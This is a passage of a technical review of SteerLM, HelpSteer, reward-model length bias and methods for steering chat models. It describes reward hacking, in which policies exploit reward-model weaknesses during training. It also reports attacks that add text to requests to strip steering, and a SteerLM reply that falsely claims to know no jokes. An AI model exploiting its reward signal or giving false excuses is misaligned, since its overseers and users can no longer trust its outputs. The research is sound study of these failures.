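The RM-Bench results show that the HelpSteer team was right to worry about length. The benchmark pairs correct answers with versions that contain a small error, and it includes concise and verbose versions of each. Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference. It chose the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% when only the wrong answer was verbose. For a second Bradley-Terry model, trained on the multilingual part, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both models learned from a single preference scale, so training on a single score can produce a strong bias toward length but does not always do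 so.

The English model still produced the better chatbot on the usual benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with it raised Llama 3.3 70B's Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, compared with 69.8 when the multilingual model was used. GPT-4 models judge that benchmark and also tend to favor longer answers, so a bias toward length may not lower the score.

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the HelpSteer2 attributes protect against this kind of exploitation. The researchers, from Pennsylvania State University, Amazon and Harvard, gave one reward model two outputs, a Bradley-Terry reward trained on preference pairs and a set of attribute scores trained on HelpSteer2. The two outputs share every layer except the last. The researchers used this reward model to train a small model, Gemma 2B, or to select among its answers,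 on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the dataset the prompts came from, served as the "gold" standard of quality.

If the training reward keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls, the language model has learned to exploit a weakness in the reward model. This happened to some extent with every existing method tested. ODIN predicts quality and length separately, but its gold score still fell during PPO, so correcting for length alone was not enough. Averaging a Bradley-Terry model with a separately trained attribute model worked better during PPO. But when picking the best of up to 405 answers, the average did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone because the attribute model was weak. Joint training beat all the alternatives in both tests.

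The jointly trained model did about as well when Zhang and colleagues used only its Bradley-Terry reward and ignored the attribute scores. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, if $r_s$ is the single reward and $r_m$ the average attribute score, then

$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon,$$

for constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$. A high single reward therefore sets a minimum for the average attribute score, though if $\varepsilon$ is large, the minimum may be too low to matter. One of the assumptions is that the attribute scores and the preferences point in broadly the same direction, which is reasonable for HelpSteer2.

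This is the best evidence that the extra ratings improve a reward model, and it differs from NVIDIA's result partly because it measures something different. But the gold standard is another reward model, which may share some of the same biases. No baseline in either test combined the preference pairs with the helpfulness rating alone, so the benefit may come from adding any human ratings.

### What NVIDIA kept

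In October 2024 NVIDIA used its 94.1% reward model and REINFORCE to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, whose prompt has no line of attribute scores. Wang and colleagues also ran PPO with the new reward model and with the older one, which predicts all five HelpSteer2 attributes.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (starting point) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
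| PPO with the older five-rating reward model | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 1,506 |
| PPO with the new reward model | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE with the new reward model | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8.74 | 57.5 | 79.3 | 1,752 |

The REINFORCE model ranked first on Arena-Hard at the time, ahead of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues caution that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was generally considered weaker than some of the models it judged. The REINFORCE model's answers were 27% longer than the starting model's, but its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose by half.

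The five-rating reward model did worse, and the model trained with it scored lower on Arena-Hard than it had before training. The comparison is not a fair test of the number of ratings, because the five-rating reward model was older, built on Llama 3 70B, and weaker to begin with. Most of the improvement on Arena-Hard came from switching from PPO to REINFORCE.

NVIDIA then stopped using the five scales, which are absent from both parts of HelpSteer3. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *HelpSteer3* that fixed dimensions may not capture everything a person has to say about an answer. For example, a low correctness score on an answer of several thousand words does not show where the mistake is. More than 7,000 people therefore wrote feedback, with two to ten sentences for each answer they reviewed, and others edited about 14,500 of the answers to fix the problems. Each piece of feedback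 opens by calling the answer not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, which keeps the helpfulness scale in verbal form. An NVIDIA system in which one model writes answers, a second criticises them and a third revises them scored 92.7 on Arena-Hard in March 2025, just ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 92.3.

The other part, HelpSteer3-Preference, has 40,476 pairs of answers, each with a preference on the same scale as before and a short explanation. General questions make up 46% of the pairs, and the rest cover code, other languages, and science and maths. Wang and colleagues also used it to train generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. These models were more accurate than Bradley-Terry models but took over 100 times as much computation per judgement, and they considered them much less practical for RLHF.

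By the end of 2025, NVIDIA was using a reasoning reward model for RLHF anyway. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a 30-billion-parameter model, describes a reward model that reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores the helpfulness of each from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. Training penalized errors in both the scores and the ranking. Like the 2024 model that scored 94.1% on RewardBench, it combines a helpfulness rating with a comparison.

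Length comes back in this recipe as a formula instead of a human rating. The model being trained writes 16 answers to each prompt. If answer $i$ has length $\ell_i$, it gets the weight

$$w_i = 1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}},$$

which is 1 for the shortest answer and 0 for the longest. Training adds half of the difference between $w_i$ and the group's average weight to the reward, and does the same for the length of the model's reasoning. If the answers are evenly spread in length, the shortest gains 0.25 and the longest loses 0.25. The shortest also gets a bonus of 0.5, but only if its quality score is in the top fifth of the group. The developers report that this cut verbosity by 30% during training without hurting accuracy.

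HelpSteer's raters also judged verbosity relative to the prompt, and this formula similarly compares only answers to the same prompt. It needs no raters, is perfectly consistent, and works on new answers without a prediction model. But it always favours shorter answers, whereas a verbosity rating can show that a long answer suited the question.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the HelpSteer3 preferences, the same kind of reward model and the same length adjustments. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) runs RLHF as a separate stage, after reinforcement learning on software engineering and on tasks that a program can check. The later *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) also uses a rule to control length. In one run, answers that do no better than their group's average lose up to 0.25 of reward once they pass 32,768 tokens.

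*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from outside NVIDIA, follows the same pattern, using a single reward score with a length penalty. It tried HelpSteer3's prompts but found that its reward model could not score the answers reliably, so it used the older HH-RLHF prompts instead.

Nemotron 3 Nano's reinforcement learning used NeMo RL, the successor to the toolkit that contains the SteerLM code. Supervised training still gives users some control over the model's reasoning, which they can turn on or off and limit to a number of tokens. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that the developers taught the model this by removing the reasoning from a random 10% of the training examples and cutting it short in another 3%. Neither control sets the complexity or verbosity of the answer.

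## How precisely can a user control the answers?

NVIDIA's later models have no score line, so nearly all the evidence on how well a score line controls the answers comes from a short demonstration in each of the 2023 SteerLM and HelpSteer papers. Changing the scores had a strong effect on verbosity and a weak effect on complexity and toxicity. The evidence on humour comes from only two prompts.

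### What good control requires

If a user raises complexity from 1 to 3 and leaves the other scores alone, the answer should become noticeably more complex. Raters should give it about a 3 for complexity, and they should do so for most questions, since a good average is little use to someone who asks only one. The answer should also stay about as long, accurate and polite as before.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) quantified most of these requirements in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*. They asked language models for answers at ten levels (0 to 9) of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness. They measured conciseness by word count. For the other attributes, GPT-4 picked the answer in each pair that showed more of the attribute, and the researchers calculated Elo ratings from its choices. On their anger scale, "Let's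 work on this issue together" rates about 860 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" about 2,134.

They fixed in advance the lowest and highest ratings that a good control should reach for each attribute, $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. With $n$ levels, the answers at level $c$ should then average

$$r^*_c = R_{\min} + \frac{c}{n-1}\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}).$$

The error is the distance between this target and the average rating the answers got. A control that moves answers only slightly in the right direction therefore has a large error. Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the ratings at one level varied from question to question, and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether each answer still addressed the question.

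None of these measures covers the attributes that the user did not change. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, dealt with those by treating a text as a point in a space with one axis per attribute, each scaled from 0 to 1. Let $d$ be the move that the user asked for and $m$ the move that the model made. The steering error is the distance between where the text should have ended up and where it did. Splitting $m$ into a part along the requested direction, $m_\parallel$, and a part at right angles to it, $m_\perp$, gives two further measures:

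$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{\big|\,\|d\|-m_\parallel\big|}{\|d\|},\qquad \text{orthogonality}=\frac{\|m_\perp\|}{\|m\|}.$$

Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot as a share of the requested change. Orthogonality is 0 if the model changed only what the user asked it to change and 1 if it changed only other things. Suppose a user wants a text to be 0.4 harder to read with its formality unchanged, and the model makes it 0.3 harder and 0.3 more formal. The steering error is 0.32, the miscalibration is 0.25 and the orthogonality is 0.71.

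### What the 2023 papers measured

| Attribute raised | Measure | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Average length in characters | 422 | 1,125 |
| Complexity | Average US school grade | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Toxicity | Average classifier score, from 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Humour | Replies to two prompts | No numbers | No numbers |

**Verbosity** is the clearest success. In the HelpSteer demonstration, Wang and colleagues increased the average answer from roughly 70 words to 190. The plain SFT model averaged 604 characters on MT-Bench, so the control can probably make answers well below the model's ordinary length as well as above it. It is harder to say whether the lowest setting makes answers as concise as the question allows, as the guidelines describe. Seventy words is far too long for a yes-or-no question but quite short for a travel article, and an average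 over mixed questions doesn't show whether the model adjusts for this.

**Complexity.** The reading grade comes from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which looks only at the length of sentences and words:

$$0.39\times\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\times\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59.$$

The rise of 0.6 grades equals adding 1.6 words to each sentence, or one syllable to every 19 words. Few readers would notice either change. HelpSteer's complexity scale runs from a child's language to an expert's, so it should cover at least ten school years.

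The formula probably misses some of the change because it ignores how much a reader needs to know. "Curvature of spacetime", for example, is harder than you would guess from its syllable count. But even by this formula, the simple gravity answer that Wang and colleagues print scores about grade 6.6 and the expert one about 9.8. That gap is roughly five times the average, so a reader who judges the control from this example will expect too much of it.

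The test conditions also seem to matter nearly as much as the setting. In the main HelpSteer evaluation, the same model with complexity set to 4 wrote at grade 8.66, compared with 9.10 at the top of the demonstration's range. That gap is almost three quarters of the change in reading grade across the demonstration's full range of complexity settings. Wang and colleagues don't explain it, but the demonstration presumably used other prompts or other values for the remaining attributes.

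To test control over toxicity, Dong and colleagues took 100 conversations with the worst rating from a set in which people had tried to provoke a language model into harmful replies. They gave SteerLM the opening message of each at four toxicity settings and scored the replies with the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier.

| Toxicity setting | Average score | Share of the total rise |
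|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.086 | 56% |
| 6 | 0.096 | 81% |
| 9 | 0.104 | 100% |

ChatGPT-3.5 scored 0.066 on the same prompts. Each increase in the setting raised SteerLM's average, as intended, but more than half of the rise came in the first third of the setting's range. The total rise was only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 100 prompts, that could mean that four replies went from harmless to as toxic as possible while 96 stayed the same, or that all 100 became slightly more toxic. Dong and colleagues report only averages, which fit either case. In both cases, a game developer could not rely on the setting to make a villain rude.

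The paper also doesn't list the other scores used. If violence and inappropriateness stayed at their defaults of 0, the score line described a highly toxic reply that was also nonviolent and perfectly appropriate. The training data can't contain many such replies, which may be part of why the control is so weak.

When humour was set to 9, SteerLM told a joke on request. At 6 or below, it replied that it didn't know any jokes. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it gave a long list of activities at humour settings from 0 to 3. At 6 it added a joking reminder to brush your teeth and go to bed on time, and at 9 it replied "By spending it with you, of course!"

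The humour setting clearly has an effect here, but a setting of 6 produced a little humour for one prompt and none for the other. The replies also changed in ways that nobody requested. The list of activities disappeared at 9, so the funniest answer was also the least useful. At 6, the model said it knew no jokes, which was false because it could tell one at 9. This is odd if helpfulness and quality were still at their usual 9. Dong and colleagues reasonably suggest that the refusal could suit a formal chatbot, but such a chatbot could also decline without giving a false excuse.

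### What nobody measured

Neither paper reports whether answers get the scores that the user requested. Length and reading grade are substitutes for verbosity and complexity ratings, and a 1,125-character answer could be a 2 or a 4 for verbosity depending on the question. NVIDIA had the data for a direct test in both projects. SteerLM's optional last step produced a requested and a predicted score line for every new answer, and comparing the two would have shown how often the model followed the request. The HelpSteer2 raters also scored answers that SteerLM models had written to randomly chosen settings, but Wang and colleagues do not report comparing the requested scores with the human ones.

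The papers do not measure side effects either, such as whether answers get longer as complexity rises or whether MT-Bench scores fall as verbosity falls. This would be useful to know because users would change these two attributes most often. The papers also do not report how much answers at one setting vary between questions, or what happens when a user changes two attributes together. They give results only for the two ends of the verbosity and complexity ranges, so a developer cannot tell whether settings 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced.

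There is also no test of how well the quality attributes control the answers. Few users want an incorrect answer, but the method relies on the model answering differently for `correctness:1` and `correctness:4`, which is why poor answers can stay in the training data.

A proper test of either version of SteerLM would have needed only 2,000 answers, one for each combination of five complexity levels, five verbosity levels and the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench. NVIDIA's prediction model could have scored every answer on all the attributes.

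NVIDIA's own description of the controls is also unreliable in places. Its cards for the 2023 and 2024 models both tell users that they can adjust creativity, complexity and verbosity. But the score line on the 2024 card contains only the five HelpSteer attributes, which don't include creativity, and HelpSteer2 has no creativity ratings. The sentence looks like a leftover from the earlier card, and someone who added `creativity:4` would be using a label that probably wasn't in the newer model's training data.

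### Attributes that move together

Correctness and helpfulness nearly always move together in HelpSteer2, and the published statistics limit how many answers can be high on one and low on the other. The averages, standard deviations and correlation give an average squared gap of about 0.19 between the two scores. An answer with a 4 on one attribute and a 0 on the other has a squared gap of 16, so at most 1.2% of the 21,362 answers, or about 260, can be like that. Reaching that limit would require every other answer to have identical scores on the two attributes, so the true number must be much smaller.

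Because so few examples distinguish the two labels, they probably act more like a single quality setting than two separate ones. The prediction model can make this worse, since it computes both scores from the same internal vector and will tend to make them similar.

Few people will ever ask for a correct but useless answer, so combinations of style attributes matter more in practice than this pair. A doctor may want an expert answer in two lines (`complexity:4,verbosity:0`), and a teacher may want a long explanation in easy words (`complexity:0,verbosity:4`). If the expert answers in the training data are usually long, the model will learn to associate `complexity:4` with length as well as vocabulary, and the doctor will get either a long answer or a simple one.

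In the 2023 experiments, the verbosity label seems to have carried information about complexity too. When Wang and colleagues retrained the model without that label, the reading grade of its answers fell by 0.33, more than half of the range that the complexity control covers. But this compares two models rather than two settings on one model, and a difference that small could also be noise.

### The same number in two datasets

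NVIDIA lowered the default for complexity and verbosity from 4 to 2 when it moved from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2. The definition of a 4 stayed the same, and a verbosity of 4 was still about as far above the average, at about 2.6 standard deviations compared with 2.7 in HelpSteer. But the same score now went with longer answers, since the average answer tripled in length while the average verbosity score rose only from 1.53 to 2.00.

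The effect on the chat models is large. On the MT-Bench questions, the 2023 model's answers averaged 1,193 characters with verbosity at its maximum, while those of the plain SteerLM model of 2024 averaged 1,444 with verbosity at 2, the middle setting, though the pretrained model and the chat training data also changed.

Scores therefore have an order but no fixed unit, like clothing sizes that vary between makers. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem in their evaluation by fixing the highest and lowest ratings beforehand, so that a given level always has the same target. SteerLM has no such fixed reference points, so the meaning of a level depends on how the prediction model learned to assign scores and on which answers the chat model was trained on.

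### Later tests of steerability

Researchers have since run the kind of test that the SteerLM papers lack, but on ordinary chat models instructed in words, so the results are only indirect evidence about score lines.

Chang and colleagues asked models to rewrite news stories, Reddit posts, passages about novels and film or television synopses. Each request was to change three of four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. For example, a model might have to make a text slightly harder to read, much shorter and less formal. There were 64 source texts with 32 requests for each. The researchers measured all four attributes with simple formulas, so mistakes by a model acting as judge could not affect the results.

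The best Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452. Choosing the target levels at random gave 0.770. Median miscalibration fell with model size, from 0.667 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.455 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Zhou and colleagues had found signs that size may hurt smooth control, but they tested different attributes on older models.

Side effects barely shrank as models got larger. The lowest median orthogonality of any model was 0.718, so the typical rewrite moved about as far in directions nobody had asked for as in the requested one. Chang and colleagues found that when a request changed reading difficulty without mentioning formality, making the text harder to read also made it more formal. A writer could change either alone, since the difficulty formula uses syllable counts and sentence lengths, while the formality formula counts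 parts of speech. The 70-billion-parameter model's error was 0.535 when a request went against the usual pattern, such as harder to read but less formal, and 0.404 when it followed the pattern.

SteerLM models learn from text with the same patterns, so they probably have a similar weakness. They have one advantage, which is that every training answer has a score for every attribute. A model can therefore separate complexity from verbosity if the data contains enough answers that are high on one and low on the other. The 2023 papers do not settle whether the data contains enough of them.

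Chang and colleagues also tested whether the models could produce better rewrites. They had the 8-billion-parameter model write several versions of each text and kept the one closest to the request. With four versions, the median error fell to 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by GPT-4.1, but each further doubling of the number of versions reduced it by at most 0.031. So the model can produce good rewrites but rarely does. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) distinguishes what generative models can produce from what people can get them to produce. It proposes measuring the difference by showing people a model's output and asking them to get the model to produce it again. A SteerLM developer could similarly generate several answers and use the prediction model to choose the one nearest to the requested scores.

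Finally, they trained the small model with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and changed one at a time.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 versions, no training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
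| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

These figures are averages, whereas the earlier ones were medians. The untrained model had few side effects mainly because it changed the text so little. Its miscalibration was close to 1, the score a model would get for returning the text unchanged, which it did for 13% of the requests. Similarly, if someone measured the side effects of SteerLM's complexity control and found them small, that might be because the control hardly changes the answers.

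Training on the full error reduced that error by 60%, nearly all through better calibration. The gap in orthogonality between requests that go against the usual pattern and ordinary requests also shrank, from 0.114 to 0.005, mostly because ordinary requests worsened from 0.216 to 0.322. Requests against the pattern improved only from 0.330 to 0.317, though Chang and colleagues cite the smaller gap as evidence that the trained model handles them better.

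A model became much better calibrated once training compared its own output with the request, which is encouraging for score-conditioned models. Plain SteerLM training doesn't include this comparison. SteerLM 2.0 training does, and it could in principle cover many combinations of scores, but NVIDIA used only one.

Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested what happens when a user sets two concepts at once. They asked three models for text at levels from 0 to 4, the same range as HelpSteer's. GPT-4.1 ranked the five results for each prompt by comparing them in pairs. The score is the rank correlation between the requested and judged orders, where 1 means the orders match perfectly and 0 means they have no relationship. The table shows the results for story writing when only one concept is set, and when a second is also set to a random level for each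 story.

| Concept | Second concept | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | Persuasiveness | 0.81 to 0.33 | 0.95 to 0.74 | 0.92 to 0.88 |
| Clarity | Politeness | 0.45 to −0.07 | 0.92 to 0.29 | 0.89 to 0.64 |
| Formality | Assertiveness | 0.93 to 0.77 | 1.00 to 0.96 | 0.98 to 0.96 |

Control got worse in every pairing, sometimes slightly and sometimes almost completely. The researchers had picked pairs of concepts that people can easily tell apart, so a writer should be able to be both clear and rude. Clarity was the hardest concept to control, and on a different task, writing arguments, Llama couldn't control it even alone (−0.02). Clarity resembles HelpSteer's coherence, which is nearly always high in modern answers, so a model sees few examples of low coherence.

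Labroo and colleagues mention SteerLM as a method that can allow smooth control of one attribute, which is a generous reading of the 2023 evidence. But a SteerLM score line always sets five to nine attributes at once, and these models struggled to control several attributes together.

A rank correlation can also make a weak control look strong, because it ignores the size of the change. SteerLM's four toxicity averages are in perfect order and would get a correlation of 1, even though they rise by a total of only 0.04.

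### Which attributes should users be able to set?

Dong and colleagues propose letting users set only some of the attributes unless they can show a legitimate need for the rest. They count games as such a need, as well as red-teaming, in which testers provoke harmful output to find weaknesses. They would rather give developers explicit control over a model's values than impose values that developers cannot change.

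A hosted application can easily restrict what users control, because it writes the score line. A developer could fix toxicity at 0 and the quality attributes at their maximum, and offer a slider for verbosity. The application would also have to remove any score line that a user types into the message. But people who run the model themselves can set every score, and NVIDIA has published the weights of its SteerLM chat models.

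The toxicity control is weak, which makes it less dangerous as well as less useful. Its highest setting produced replies only a little more toxic than ChatGPT's on average. NVIDIA's 2024 model has no toxicity attribute in its score line. Complexity and verbosity are then the only settings a user has much reason to change, and only verbosity has been shown to change answers very much.

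## Would instructions in words or other steering methods do as well?

Verbosity is the only SteerLM control that clearly works, but most chat models will also write a shorter answer if the user asks for one. The score line's usefulness depends on how it compares with other ways of making a model adjustable. These methods differ greatly in what a developer has to do to add an attribute, such as formality.

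| Method | What the user or developer sets | What a new attribute costs |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM score line | A number for each attribute | Human ratings of thousands of answers, then retraining the prediction model and the chat model |
| Labels in words | A phrase from a short fixed list | A judge to label answers with the new phrases, then retraining |
| Written instructions | Any sentence | Nothing, if the model follows instructions well |
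| Conditioning on several rewards | Target rewards, or the weight of each goal | A reward model or a set of scores for the new goal, then retraining |
| Changing internal activations | A direction and sometimes a strength | A set of contrasting prompts, and for some methods a short training run |

### Labels in words

A model has to learn from scratch what the 2 in `helpful:2` means, but it has already learned something about what "very helpful" means. Abadal Lloret and colleagues use this difference in a method called ALT (alignment with textual feedback). The model writes answers, a judge describes each one with a phrase from a short list, and the model is trained to produce each answer given its prompt and phrase. The model then writes new answers with the best phrase in front of the prompt, and the cycle repeats. Quark differs mainly in using new tokens, which mean nothing to the model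 at first.

ALT, which replaces Quark's tokens with words, did better than Quark in two tests. With GPT-2 and five phrases from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", the average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations fell from 0.148 to 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported 62% reduction compared with PPO is probably too large, because PPO's score came from an older version of the toxicity classifier. Switching to the newer version alone lowered Quark's score from 0.196 to 0.148. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred Quark's summary to PPO's 36% of the time and ALT's to PPO's 50% of the time. ALT needed about 19,000 training prompts to match PPO, which used 116,000.

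SteerLM's labels already contain words, since `helpful:2` names the attribute, so a third test is more relevant. Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues and had GPT-3.5 Turbo put every answer into one of four categories. ALT used the category names as labels. The researchers' version of SteerLM used the same categories rewritten as numbers:

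| Category | ALT's label | Label in the SteerLM version |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Harmless and very helpful | `harmful:0,helpful:2` |
| Good | Harmless and helpful | `harmful:0,helpful:1` |
| Useless | Harmless and not helpful | `harmful:0,helpful:0` |
| Harmful | Harmful | `harmful:1,helpful:0` |

Over 20 rounds of training, the number of ALT's answers in the best category rose by 49% and the number in the harmful one fell by 50%. ALT gave fewer harmful answers than a DPO model and was nearly as helpful. The SteerLM version also became less harmful, but mainly by becoming less helpful, for example by declining to answer or changing the subject. Neither of its two helpful categories grew compared with the SFT model that training started from.

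The SteerLM version's answers also drifted far from the SFT model, as their very high perplexity shows, while ALT's perplexity stayed close to DPO's. High perplexity isn't always bad, since the replies people preferred in Anthropic's own data reach about 190 by the same measure. But the one sample shown from the SteerLM version, a reply to a question about a shampoo prank, says that the user's sister is not a living person. ALT's reply is coherent but no more useful.

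This is weak evidence against SteerLM as NVIDIA built it. This version took its labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo, not from a model of human ratings, and it trained for 20 rounds almost entirely on its own answers. It is in effect ALT with numbers for labels, so comparing the two is a clean test of words against numbers. The large gap between them is surprising because the labels carry identical information. Some of it could be luck, since the model was small and each method was apparently run only once.

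Words helped only when they came from a fixed list. When Abadal Lloret and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write a short comment on each summary in its own words, the trained model did no better than the SFT model it started from (a 51% win rate). GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary, a consistency problem that ratings also have. A list of four or five phrases is a rating scale with named points, so a SteerLM developer could adopt ALT's main idea by writing "expert-level" in place of `complexity:4`.

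ALT is not yet adjustable, though. The researchers always conditioned it on the best phrase at run time, and they leave offering users a choice of phrases to future work.

### Written instructions

In November 2026, Castillo and colleagues compared written instructions with a SteerLM-style list of scores, as baselines for Mancelle-3B, the model they had pretrained with attribute labels. They took a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that had been through ordinary SFT and fine-tuned two copies on about 361,000 conversations in which GPT-4.1 mini had written each reply around some concept without naming it. One copy was trained with an instruction about the concept before each question, and the other with a list of up to four short labels, each with a level from 0 to 10.

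The test used ten replies about each of 100 concepts that were not in the training data, such as "terms related to connections in electrical circuits and network structures". A language model scored every reply from 0 to 2 on how clearly it included the concept, whether it answered the question, and how fluent it was.

| Model | How it received the concept | Concept | Answers the question | Fluency |
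|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, ordinary SFT only | Instruction | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on score lists | Score list | 1.13 | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Pythia, fine-tuned on instructions | Instruction | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Instruction | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Instruction | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |
| Mancelle-3B | Separate control channel | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |

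Pythia scores about 0.27 without steering, because some replies touch on the concept by chance. Above that baseline, the score list steered it about two thirds as much as the instruction did, at the same quality. The rows for Qwen and SmolLM3 may matter more to a developer. Both are small chat models with ordinary (though much more extensive) training. A plain instruction steered them slightly more than the score list steered Pythia, with better fluency and no steering data.

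Castillo and colleagues point out that their comparison favours the written instructions. The copy trained on instructions got them in the same form in training and testing. The copy trained on score lists learned from lists describing the reply that followed, but at test time there was no reply yet, so the researchers picked the four labels whose descriptions were most similar to the concept's. This matching is crude, since across all 844 features behind the labels, scores chosen this way had a similarity of only 0.03 to scores computed from example texts, where 1 would be a perfect match.

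Another result suggests that the matching was the weak point. Mancelle-3B, which the researchers had built to follow such features, scored only 1.10 when the features were chosen in the same way, almost the same as the score-list copy of Pythia. With features computed from examples, it scored 1.31. So the list's low score could be mostly due to translating a concept into the wrong labels, which wouldn't happen to a user who sets `verbosity:0`.

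The attributes were also very different from NVIDIA's. Every SteerLM training answer has a score for helpfulness, verbosity and the other attributes, so each label appears tens of thousands of times in training. Castillo and colleagues had hundreds of labels for subjects and themes, with at most four on a reply, and did not test quality ratings. The test a SteerLM developer would most want is a comparison of `complexity:0` with "explain this to a child" on the same model, and none of the researchers in this section ran it.

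Castillo and colleagues also tested how well steering survives when someone works against it. The attacker adds text to the user's request to make the model drop the concept while still writing fluently. The results depend on the attacker:

| Share of the concept score kept | Fine-tuned on score lists | Fine-tuned on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A language model proposes and revises the added text | 73% | 85% |
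| An attacker trained with reinforcement learning writes it | 82% | 69% |

Neither words nor numbers were clearly more robust, since each held up better in one case. An attacker with access to the model's weights removed well over half of the steering from both copies. Models not trained to follow steering instructions did much worse against the first attacker. Qwen kept 26% of its concept score and SmolLM3 kept 19%. Mancelle-3B kept 92% because its settings enter through a channel that the user's text cannot change.

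SteerLM's score line is ordinary text, so it lacks this protection. But it comes after the user's message, whereas the list in this experiment came before the question. A model might give the score line more weight because it comes last in the prompt, though Castillo and colleagues did not test that.

Instructions have one large advantage regardless of these numbers, because adding a new attribute takes only one sentence. But Chang and Labroo and their colleagues found that ordinary chat models given instructions changed things nobody had asked them to change and struggled with two concepts at once.

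### Conditioning on several rewards

A SteerLM user sets a level for each attribute, while in a related group of methods the user weights the goals against each other, for example 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness. The usual such method is multi-objective RLHF, which trains a separate PPO model for each mix, using the weighted sum of the rewards. The best results form a Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where a model cannot gain on one reward without losing on another.

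Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, replaced the separate models with one. They scored existing answers with several reward models, wrote the scores to one decimal place after each prompt, and trained Llama 2 7B on the result with ordinary SFT. These steps are close to SteerLM's. Because few answers in the data scored well on every reward, they added rounds in which the model writes new answers. For each prompt, they requested the maximum score on every reward except one, which they set to a random value. They scored the new answers with the reward models and kept an answer in the training set only if at least one of its scores was above the 70th percentile for that reward.

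At run time, a formula turns the user's weights into target rewards. With $N$ rewards, and with $r_i^{\min}$ and $r_i^{\max}$ as the lowest and highest values of reward $i$ in the training data, a weight $w_i$ becomes

$$R_i=\begin{cases} r_i^{\max} & \text{if } w_i\ge 1/N,\\ r_i^{\min}+N w_i\,(r_i^{\max}-r_i^{\min}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a user weights helpfulness at 70% and harmlessness at 30%, the targets are therefore the highest helpfulness in the data and harmlessness 60% of the way up its range. Setting each target in proportion to its weight gave worse results.

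Rewards-in-Context reached a better Pareto front than multi-objective RLHF and than Rewarded Soups, which trains one PPO model per reward and averages their weights. This held for pairs of goals in dialogue (harmlessness or humour against helpfulness) and in summarising. Rewards-in-Context also used less compute, taking 153 GPU-hours with two rounds of new answers or 54 with none, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for multi-objective RLHF, which trained a separate PPO model for each of five mixes of goals.

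On summarisation, Rewards-in-Context won partly because of its starting point. Llama 2 was already good at staying faithful to the original post. The SFT stage before PPO damaged this ability and neither RLHF method restored it, whereas Rewards-in-Context trained from the base model. A bigger concern is that the same reward models labelled the training data and graded the test answers, because the method's scores collapsed when Lee and colleagues regraded it with other reward models.

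Yang and colleagues list three differences from SteerLM. Their method aims for the best trade-offs between goals. It uses decimal rewards, while SteerLM uses a few whole numbers. It also requests reward combinations near the front of best trade-offs, while SteerLM's optional last step reuses combinations from its data. The decimals may help a model reach rewards above those in its data, which a scale that stops at 4 rules out. Yang and colleagues also plotted the reward they requested against the reward the answers received, one reward at a time, and the two rose together. The SteerLM papers have no such plot for the human ratings.

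A method from 2026 keeps the weights in the prompt and goes back to PPO. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, maximise the weighted sum of the rewards minus a penalty,

$$\max\big(\mathrm{MSE}(\mathbb{E}[R],\,p)-\phi,\;0\big),$$

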